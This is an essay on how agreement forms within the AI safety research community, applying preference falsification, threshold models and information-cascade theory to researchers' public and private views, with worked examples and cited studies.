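# Preference Falsification and Information Cascades in the AI Safety Research Community

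## The AI safety research community and four explanations of agreement

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the people who do or support this work: researchers, funders, safety staff at AI companies, and writers on a handful of web forums. Policy-makers and journalists ask them how dangerous AI is, when it might match the best human researchers, and what to do about it. When most of the community gives the same answer, an outsider has to decide how much evidence that agreement provides that the answer is right.

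How much evidence agreement provides depends on how the researchers reached their answers. Suppose 101 researchers face a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one judges and the other hundred repeat the verdict, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and a 101-to-0 vote provides no more evidence than one opinion. Independent judges of this quality would usually split about 61 to 40, so near-unanimity means either that the evidence is far stronger than supposed here or that they did not judge independently. If some of the hundred privately disagree but keep quiet, the vote also overstates how many researchers accept the verdict.

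### Who belongs to the community

In September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Large employers include the UK government's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office, the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and METR, a non-profit that tests what new models can do. These figures are rough because they rest on public staff pages, leave out university researchers who do not use the AI safety label, and include some institutes where only a fraction of the staff work on severe risks. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on AI's safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. That is too low for the whole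 field but may be right for the companies she was writing about.

Many newcomers arrive through fellowships, short programmes that pair a junior researcher with an established one. Applications to MATS, the best-known fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but some 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should still finish in 2026, about twice as many people as the field employed a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. Employers often want recruits who already share the mission, and for non-research roles a personal contact may be the most promising way in. So a fairly small number of senior people choose and teach the newcomers.

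Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the rationalist movement, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems act according to human values.) A writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

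### How closely its members are connected

Co-authorship is the easiest tie to measure. *What holds AI safety together* covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which doctoral students in social science picked by hand. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and the study linked any two people who had written a paper together. More than 95% of the authors fell into a single connected network. Less than 10% of the authors had several affiliations, often researchers who had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, but this group made up more than 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below elite universities in centrality, because their staff wrote mainly with one another.

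The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a connected field than it seems. The papers average at least nine authors each, so a few shared authors are enough to connect most of the network. The students also drew on reading lists that the community treats as its canon, including LessWrong's selection of its best posts, and anyone who starts from a canon will probably find a connected field.

Other ties are harder to count and probably matter more. Transformer traces them through METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is the field's best-known funder, with more than $205 million in grants since January 2024, and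 METR has hired some of its former staff. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Most of these people live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Other fields, including academia, have similar ties, but they mean that a person who disagrees in public may be disagreeing with an employer, a grant-maker and a friend at once.

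Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how such a group keeps itself going in a qualitative study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at four sites of activity: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The circles include effective altruism (a movement to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and the study of existential risk. In the merged community, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

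Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how the community maintains itself with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. The path is recognisable, but it fits all four explanations of agreement in this section. The student may have found the arguments sound, may have joined because they already appealed, may have copied people who seemed clever, or may have learned what not to say. Explaining how the community maintains itself therefore doesn't establish whether its members would think the same without it.

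### Contact with critics and with universities

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, and many of them dispute the safety community's priorities. If the two groups often worked together, safety researchers would at least have kept agreeing after hearing from informed critics. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the groups collaborate in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors in the same way and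 built the collaboration network from the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same camp. Random pairing would produce about half, and fewer than 1% of random reshufflings of the camp labels produced a share that high.

The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. The figure appears to cover only specialists and to leave out authors with mixed records, who make up just over half of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller also give a rate for each camp: 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within ethics. Those rates imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two camps. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, within a camp, which leaves no room for collaborations involving mixed authors.

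A second finding is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. (The abstract refers to papers, but the results are for authors.) The figure is 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few hubs comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the texts of AI safety and AI ethics papers instead of their co-authorship. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on how much each engaged with the other field's positions, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side. I would not read much hostility into the 95.4%, since technical papers on almost any subject ignore neighbouring disciplines. But it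 does mean that safety papers rarely discuss criticism from ethics.

Both academics and safety researchers had reasons to keep their distance. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The main concern in the article is that a few ideas then come to dominate. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed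 its popularity to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

Conference records suggest the opposite. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Of all the safety papers it identified, 97.1% appeared at mainstream AI conferences. Most of this growth seems to come from outside the close-knit community. At three leading machine-learning conferences, 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 had a traceable tie to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, though some ties will have been missed.

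The papers' topics explain how both pictures can be accurate. Of 2,328 safety papers at those three conferences since 2019, 657 dealt with interpretability and 8 with strategy and forecasting. University researchers now examine the community's technical methods in large numbers, but their conference papers give almost no scrutiny to its opinions about how great the danger is, how soon it will come and what to do about it.

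Research methods are narrow inside universities too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and they valued research with human subjects less.

### Terms

A *private belief* is what a person actually thinks, and a *public statement* is what they say where colleagues, employers or funders can hear. *Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misstating one's view to avoid expected social or material penalties. For example, a researcher falsifies her preference if she considers interpretability a dead end but praises it in a grant application because she expects the funder to turn down sceptics.

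*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group wrongly think that their own view is rare in it. Suppose thirty of the forty people at a workshop doubt that interpretability will work, but each of the thirty thinks everyone else expects it to work. If they all keep quiet, their doubt stays hidden without anyone lying.

*Deference* means adopting someone else's conclusion because one trusts their judgment. A new fellow who expects human-level AI in 2030 because his mentor does is deferring. His *independent impression* is the view he would hold if he gave no weight to what others conclude, which might be 2040. Deferring is often sensible, since the mentor may well know more, but it is a mistake to count the fellow's survey answer of "2030" as a second independent forecast.

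An *information cascade* is a sequence in which people rationally follow others' earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. For example, two laboratories might each get an encouraging pilot result and choose to work on interpretability. A third might get a discouraging result but follow them anyway, reasoning that two laboratories probably know more than one. A fourth would then see three laboratories in agreement and be unable to tell that the third had a discouraging result.

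*Self-selection* is agreement that arises because people who already agree join, get hired or stay. If a fellowship attracts only applicants who already fear human extinction, its graduates will fear it too, whatever the fellowship teaches them.

### Four explanations compared

The remaining explanation, which flatters the community, is that people agree because they have seen the same good evidence. It deserves to be taken as seriously as the others, since physicists agree about a great deal without anyone suspecting a cascade. But how well shared evidence justifies agreement depends on how well it has been checked. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and had a single coder, and the confidence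 interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. Still, if a hundred people agree because they have read the same unreplicated experiment, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that experiment.

| Explanation | Private beliefs | Anonymous poll | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Match public statements; most people would reach the same view alone | Same result as in public, with similar independent impressions | Opinion moves in proportion to the strength of the evidence |
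| Self-selection | Match public statements; many people held the view before they joined | Same result among members; more dissent among leavers, rejected applicants and outsiders | Members with firm prior views move slowly; those who change their minds may leave, so agreement inside persists |
| Information cascade | Match public statements, but rest on other people's choices; independent impressions vary | Same result as in public, unless the poll asks for independent impressions | Private evidence changes little; strong public evidence can reverse opinion quickly |
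| Preference falsification | Differ from public statements | More dissent than in public | Private beliefs move while public statements stay put, then public opinion may shift suddenly |

People in a cascade believe what they say, and they have done nothing dishonest in trusting those who spoke before them, whereas people who falsify know that their words and beliefs differ. Anonymity may therefore reveal dissent that people who falsify are hiding, but it wouldn't change the answers of people in a cascade. To detect a cascade, a pollster has to ask what people would think if they set their colleagues' views aside, and many of them may no longer know.

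Anonymity is also hard to promise in a field this small. A job title, a type of employer and a city may be enough to identify a respondent, and respondents who suspect this will answer as they would in public. A poll that finds a gap between private and public opinion is therefore stronger evidence for falsification than a poll that finds no gap is evidence against it.

A sudden change of opinion does not distinguish a cascade from preference falsification either, because both can end abruptly. People's later accounts are more useful. After a cascade breaks, people say they changed their minds, whereas after falsification ends, they say they had held the new view for years, although some who say this will not have held it.

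The four explanations can also apply to the same person. A researcher may have entered the field because she already feared advanced AI. She may also base her view of interpretability on evidence she has checked, take her forecast from a colleague, and keep her doubts about a funder's strategy to herself.

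## Preference falsification: when people misstate what they think

Timur Kuran set out a model of preference falsification in two 1987 papers, then used it to explain how a government that many of its subjects had apparently long disliked could look secure one year and fall to revolution the next. He argued that people hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. The same thing could happen in a research field if most people doubt a plan and each waits for someone else to say so.

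The definition in Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, counts any gap between a private and a public preference as falsification. It covers a scientist who asserts the opposite of what he believes, and also milder conduct that most people would call tact, such as keeping a doubt quiet or sounding keener than one is.

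### What a speaker weighs

Suppose a researcher thinks her colleagues' plan to spend three years on interpretability will fail. In his book, Kuran distinguishes three kinds of utility that bear on what she says. Intrinsic utility comes from the decision itself, since she would be better off if her colleagues dropped the plan. Reputational utility comes from how people treat her because of what she says. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of speaking her mind, which she gives up if she pretends to agree.

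Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a model with only two of the three. One citizen's stance hardly affects who governs a country, so he assumed that people take the outcome as given and weigh only reputation against integrity, his earlier name for the expressive part. To apply the model to the researcher, let *x* be her private belief about the plan, from 0 (certain it will work) to 1 (certain it will fail). Let *S* be the share of colleagues she expects to voice doubt, with influential colleagues counting for more. She can endorse the plan or voice doubt, and her utility is then:

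- if she endorses it: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- if she voices doubt: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational reward for joining each camp, and both rise with the size of the camp. N is the value of integrity, which rises as her statement gets closer to her belief. She voices doubt once

f(1 − S) − F(S) ≤ N(x) − N(1 − x).

The left side is the standing she loses by dissenting, and the right side is what she gains in integrity. As more colleagues speak, the left side shrinks and the right side stays the same. Her threshold is the value of *S* at which the two are equal.

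Kuran leaves the functions general, so the numbers in this example are made up. Each camp's reward is 10 times its share of the group, and integrity is worth 4 times the closeness of statement to belief. A researcher who is certain the plan will fail then says so once 30% of her colleagues do. One who leans the same way less firmly, at *x* = 0.75, waits for 40%. If a funder doubles the reward for endorsing the plan, the certain researcher's threshold rises from 30% to about 53%, though her opinion of the plan hasn't changed. Under the original rewards, she would speak even if no one else did if integrity were worth 10 times the closeness instead of 4.

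Two of Kuran's simplifications suit revolutions better than research. He assumes that nobody takes a middle position, because political parties deal harshly with freethinkers. But researchers routinely hedge, and saying "I'm unsure about this" may carry little penalty. He also drops intrinsic utility, which is reasonable in a country of millions but less so in a meeting of ten, where one good objection might change the decision. Both simplifications probably make his model overestimate falsification in small research groups.

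### Ten researchers with the same doubt

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already studied what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another. He imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot, but the example works equally well with ten researchers who all privately doubt a plan.

Suppose the ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a researcher's threshold is the number of others who must speak before that researcher will. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. That prompts the one with threshold 1, those two prompt the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. An observer would conclude that the group had turned against the plan.

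Now suppose the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has exchanged a permanent post for a one-year contract. (Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike.) The first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else now needs at least two speakers. An observer would see one dissenter and nine supporters, even though all ten doubt the plan as much as before. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

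In each round, the people who speak are those whose thresholds are no higher than the number who spoke in the previous round. The process stops when that number no longer changes. Where it stops depends on whether there is a gap near the bottom of the distribution of thresholds, and the average threshold gives very little information about that. For example, if ten people would each speak as soon as one other person did, their average threshold is only 1, but none of them ever speaks.

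Chance can create such a gap. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one instigator but nobody willing to join a single rioter. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, although the city's overall mix of thresholds would produce a full riot. Groups of ten researchers drawn in the same way would have at most one person speak out about 48% of the time. If staff at one AI company criticise its plans openly and staff at another don't, the two groups may still have similar private beliefs.

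Friendships also affect whether people join a protest. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot when half the crowd has. Only 48 of the 100 have joined, but 15 of his 20 friends are among them. If he counts each friend twice, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Friendships can also keep a protest from spreading. When Granovetter's colleague simulated friendships in a crowd where all 100 people would otherwise riot, the most common result was a single rioter. In a community where colleagues are often also friends or housemates, close ties might spread dissent or stop it, depending on who knows whom.

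The ten-person example makes group behaviour look more fragile than it probably is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model and found that outcomes became less sensitive to small changes in the group. This is plausible, since people sometimes speak on impulse. If the third researcher voices her doubt without waiting for more colleagues to speak first, she bridges the gap and the remaining eight follow.

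### Why reversals surprise people

Nobody in these groups can see the thresholds. A researcher knows her own private beliefs and perhaps those of a few friends, but only the public statements of everyone else. If people keep their doubts to themselves, she will underestimate how common those doubts are and overestimate how much it would take for people to voice them.

Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin had been just as wrong about Russia. Early in 1917 he told a Swiss audience that men of his age would not live to see the great explosion.

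To explain such errors, Kuran defined a measure of how much potential change is hidden when a situation looks stable. It is the share of people who would end up switching sides, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start the switching. In two of his examples, the government starts with unanimous public support. In the first, a jump of 50% is needed and opposition then grows to 80%, so the measure is 0.3. In the second, everyone switches after a jump of 20%, so the measure is 0.8.

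The event that sets off a reversal may also have little to do with the complaint behind it. In the model, a group can grow increasingly opposed to a plan without anyone speaking, as long as even the plan's firmest opponents won't speak until others do. Lower penalties for dissent can end the silence, and so can news that many others privately agree. Kuran argues that lighter repression helped start both the French and the Iranian revolutions. Shortly before the Iranian revolution, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed some open trials.

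After a revolution, the reversal looks inevitable. People who kept quiet now have reason to describe their old discontent and even to exaggerate it, so historians find plenty of evidence for deep causes. Kuran adds that people rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, which after a revolution is evidence of discontent. They also expect large events to have large causes, so they overlook accidents and small misjudgements. He praises Alexis de Tocqueville for writing about the French Revolution almost entirely from documents that predated it, because Frenchmen of every background had since tried to hide what they used to think. The same precaution would help anyone studying a change of opinion among researchers, since an email from before the change is better evidence than an interview after it.

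Surprise alone is poor evidence of hidden preferences, because experts may have been studying the wrong things. In *Explaining the Unexpected*, Walters and Howard (2014) blamed trends in political science for leaving scholars ill-prepared to explain the uprisings of 1989 in Eastern Europe and 2011 in the Arab world. That may well be true of scholars, but academic trends are a less plausible explanation for why Khomeini was surprised by the revolution he led.

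### Reputational cascades and lost arguments

This section has so far taken the pressure to conform as given. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how it can build up. They focused on public scares about modest risks. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where people discovered buried chemical waste in the 1970s.

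In a reputational cascade, people endorse a view to win approval or avoid disapproval, and each endorsement adds to the pressure on the rest. Suppose a few ambitious politicians denounce a company after a waste spill. The first people to notice see a chance to look virtuous and join in. Others hear about it and join for the same reason, until everyone who cares enough about their reputation has taken part. If people didn't differ in how much they care or how soon they hear, they would all join at once. An information cascade looks the same from outside, but people in it follow others because they think the others know something. Kuran and Sunstein consider purely informational cascades rare, since most people want to know the truth, to be liked and to speak their minds.

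Some people do more than publicly agree with a group. They may criticise someone whose opinion they privately share, because punishing a group's opponents is a good way to please the group. Others act before anyone pressures them. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may exaggerate the danger in case opinion later turns against people who stayed calm. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance.

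People who misstate their views can either understate or overstate their concern. Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical advisers and plays it up for reporters, so that neither audience hears what she thinks. A researcher worried about AI could do the same, sounding relaxed to a machine-learning department that considers the subject fringe and alarmed at a safety workshop. The theory doesn't imply that a community worried about AI is privately either less or more worried than it says.

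Kuran also argues that a person who hides a preference usually has to hide the reasons for it, and may have to repeat reasons she considers bad. Kuran and Sunstein call this knowledge falsification. They imagine a Love Canal resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting, and who finds neighbours and newspaper articles that agree with her. As people with doubts keep quiet, she finds fewer of both and begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins the majority, and in time no one doubts the majority view.

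In research, preference falsification could do harm even if the silent doubters are wrong, because other researchers can't answer, test or improve an objection that nobody writes down. Newcomers then read only the case in favour of the prevailing view and sincerely accept it. By that stage the falsification is hard to detect, because even a perfectly anonymous poll would find no gap between what the newcomers believe and what they say. Their agreement would seem to come from shared evidence, although their predecessors had withheld the evidence against the view.

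### A field experiment in Saudi Arabia

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) measured private disagreement directly, which historical cases can't do because most people who hid their views left no record of them. It studied what young married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women working outside the home, and what they believed other men thought. Husbands there commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job.

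A survey company recruited 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered anonymously on their phones, seated so that neighbours couldn't see their screens. In this setting, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The economists also asked each man to guess how many others in his session had agreed, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

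The economists then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had seen the figure, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. The difference is suggestive, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Men who had guessed too high did not respond to the information, although the difference in response between low and high guessers was not statistically significant.

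Three to five months later the company telephoned the men again, and the analysis includes 381 of them.

| Husband's report | Did not see the true figure | Saw the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

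The rise in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. The husbands reported all of this themselves, and some may have told the interviewer what they thought he wanted to hear. A second experiment avoided that problem. A survey firm offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for higher pay. Learning that most young married men supported women working raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%, and according to the firm's records, more of them turned up.

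The men might also have exaggerated their support in the survey. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a list experiment in a national sample of about 1,500, in which some people saw a list of opinions and others saw the same list with the sensitive one added. Each person reported only how many he agreed with, so nobody revealed his view of any single item. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who hold the sensitive opinion. By this method, 80% supported women working outside the home, compared with 82% when asked directly.

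This is good evidence of pluralistic ignorance, and of people acting on it. The evidence for preference falsification in the strict sense is weaker, because the economists did not record what the men told one another. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men badly misjudged what other men thought. Men who often discussed it were nearly right. The men in Riyadh may therefore have misjudged one another more because they kept quiet than because they lied. Even among those who learned what other men thought, two-thirds took the gift card, so revealing hidden support did not start anything like a revolution.

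AI safety researchers discuss their subject far more than these men discussed theirs. If the Saudi pattern carries over, they should judge one another's beliefs fairly well on questions they argue about constantly, but badly on awkward ones, such as whether a particular funder has good judgement. Anyone surveying AI safety researchers can test this by asking them, as the economists did, both what they think and what they expect others to answer.

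### Could any observation count against the theory?

Critics can fairly complain that hidden preferences explain too much. A proponent can attribute researchers' silence to fear, their speaking up to enough others having spoken first, and twenty years without change to the lack of the right spark. Kuran's view of evidence makes this problem worse. In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran (1990) argues that a man who joins a riot reveals only that he would rather riot than not. This doesn't show that he wants a new government. The argument is sensible, but if actions don't reveal people's private preferences, we can't use them to refute claims about those preferences either.

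*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulated individuals to test Kuran's account of why political cascades are possible but rare. Such simulations can show that the mechanism produces the pattern he describes, but not that real people keep quiet for the reasons he gives.

The way out is to measure private beliefs separately from public statements, and to do it before the outcome is known. The Saudi experiment was a test of this kind, and pluralistic ignorance could have failed it: the men's guesses might have been accurate, or the correction might have changed nothing. For a claim that AI safety researchers are hiding doubts about some plan, three results would count heavily against it:

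- A list experiment finds no more doubt than researchers express under their own names.
- Researchers with little to lose, such as those with tenure or their own money, say the same as those whose grants are up for renewal.
- Researchers who learn that many colleagues share a doubt, or who no longer face a penalty for voicing it, say nothing new.

Someone who believes that people are hiding doubts could explain away any one of these three. For instance, tenured professors could still lose friends, and the newcomers may have stopped having doubts. But anyone who held that belief despite all three would no longer be relying on evidence.

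Thresholds can also be tested, though with some difficulty. Granovetter suggested inferring each person's threshold from the order in which people act, but admitted that this is circular unless one then predicts a new case. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He related thresholds to the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict the course of events in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of ordinary regression when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions, so this is a modest success at best.

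A threshold model is also of little use when almost everyone would act, or refuse to act, regardless of what others did. In an example Granovetter borrows from Max Weber, people in a street all put up their umbrellas mostly because it is raining. A frightening new AI system could likewise lead a hundred researchers to speak up in the same week, even if none of them had been waiting for the others. An open letter, such as the one from AI company employees in 2026, is therefore not enough to show that its signatories had been hiding their views. Showing that would require a record of what they privately thought before they signed.

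## Information cascades: when people copy what others concluded

A group can also agree on a wrong answer when nobody is hiding their views. Two papers from 1992 showed how this happens in an information cascade, even if everyone is perfectly rational.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one at a time outside two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. But the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A. The second person has a tip for B, which cancels out the tip for A that she infers from the first person's choice, so she falls back on the 51% and picks A too.

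She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the next arrival learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people eat at A, although comparing tips would have made them almost certain that B was better. Ignoring her tip was sensible for her but bad for everyone behind her. If she had followed it, the next person would have chosen B, and so would everyone else.

### Where private evidence stops counting

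In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how often a group goes wrong in this way. To apply their model to research, suppose that Alma, Bruno, Carla and Dev decide in turn whether to join a new research agenda, which is equally likely to be promising or a dead end. Each has run a private pilot study that gives the right answer with probability *p* = 0.7. They can see what earlier researchers decided but not their pilot results.

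Alma has only her pilot to go on. She joins if it went well and stays out if it went badly.

Bruno can work out Alma's result from her decision. If she joined and his own pilot went well, he joins too. If she joined but his pilot went badly, the two results cancel out, so the odds are even again and he tosses a coin.

Carla sees that both have joined. Alma's pilot must have gone well, and Bruno's probably did, though he may have had a bad pilot and joined on a coin toss. They would both join 59.5% of the time if the agenda is promising and 19.5% of the time if it is a dead end. Before looking at her own pilot, Carla therefore puts the chance that the agenda is promising at 75%. A good pilot would raise that to 88%, and a bad one would lower it to 57%, which still favours joining, so her own result doesn't affect her decision.

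Dev knows that Carla would have joined regardless of her pilot's result, so he learns nothing from her decision. He starts from the same 75% and also joins regardless of his own result, as does every researcher after him. If Alma and Bruno had both stayed out, everyone after them would have stayed out too. If one had joined and the other had stayed out, their results would have cancelled out, and Carla would have relied on her own pilot, as Alma did.

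### How often everyone is wrong

After Alma and Bruno have decided, there are three possibilities:

- Both are right, with probability p² + p(1−p)/2 = p(1+p)/2.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1−p)² + p(1−p)/2 = (1−p)(2−p)/2.
- They disagree, with probability p(1−p), and the process starts again with Carla and Dev.

Let *W* be the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer. Either the first pair is wrong, or they disagree and the group faces the same chance *W* all over again, so

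W = (1−p)(2−p)/2 + p(1−p)W,

which gives

W = (1−p)(2−p) / 2(1−p+p²).

With *p* = 0.7, this is 0.195/0.79, or 24.7%. A larger group doesn't help, because the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is only 0.04%. The table compares cascades with majority votes among people who judge separately.

| Accuracy of each person | One person wrong | Cascade wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
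|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 35.2% | about 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 21.6% | about 0.001% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 10.4% | practically never |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.8% | practically never |

A cascade of a thousand researchers is therefore a little more reliable than one researcher and a little less reliable than three who judge separately.

Rational people in a cascade would know this. Dev should be 75% confident from watching the others, and so should the hundredth researcher. If she is 99% sure because 99 colleagues agree, she has counted copied conclusions as independent ones. So when nearly everyone in a group makes the same choice and is very confident about it, a rational cascade can explain the agreement but not the confidence.

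A group can be less accurate when the person who goes first is better informed. Suppose everyone's accuracy is 70% except Alma's, which is 71%, and everyone knows this. Bruno has slightly more reason to trust her decision than his own pilot, so he copies her, and so does everyone else. The group is right 71% of the time. If Alma's accuracy is 69% instead, Bruno follows his own pilot, later researchers learn from both of them, and the group is right about 80% of the time. Real people don't know one another's accuracy this precisely, but a respected researcher who announces a view early could well have this effect.

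Researchers often choose among many possible directions instead of two, and Banerjee's main model is closer to that. It has a continuous range of options, only one of which works. A share α of people have a lead, which is right with probability β, and the rest have none. Nobody can tell whether an earlier person was following a lead. In this model, the chance that nobody ever tries the option that works is

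(1−α)(1−β) / (1 − α(1−β)).

If half the people have leads and half the leads are right, the chance that nobody finds the option that works is one in three, however many people there are. This happens when somebody follows a bad lead and a person with no lead copies them. Everyone else then sees two people making the same choice and takes the second as confirmation. If they had all chosen without looking at one another, about a quarter of them would have found the option that works.

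### Coarse choices, hidden reasons and a fixed order

These results depend on Carla having only two options. Suppose each researcher instead publishes a probability that the agenda is promising. Alma's pilot goes well and she publishes 70%, then Bruno's goes well and he publishes 84%. Carla publishes 93% if her pilot goes well and 70% if it goes badly, so Dev can work out her result from her number. After 101 researchers, the published figure reflects all 101 pilots.

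Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise Lee (1993), *On the convergence of informational cascades*, as showing that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. Other economists have since constructed counterexamples, so fine-grained choices don't guarantee this. People also round their numbers. If a forum's readers remember only whether a colleague's estimate was above or below 50%, they learn no more than they would from a yes or a no.

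Cascades also depend on how strong anyone's private evidence can be. In 2000, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that a group can get stuck on the wrong answer if there is a limit to the strength of any one person's evidence. If there is no limit, someone eventually has evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd, and the group settles on the right answer. A mathematician can overrule the crowd with a proof, but a researcher with a new argument about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in twenty years probably can't, so large strategic questions are more exposed to cascades than technical ones.

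People can also explain their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, compares groups that see only one another's actions with groups that also see the private evidence. When people see the evidence, it keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice. Both kinds of group end up unanimous, so an outsider can't tell them apart by unanimity alone. It helps to ask whether a newcomer could list the separate pieces of evidence behind the view.

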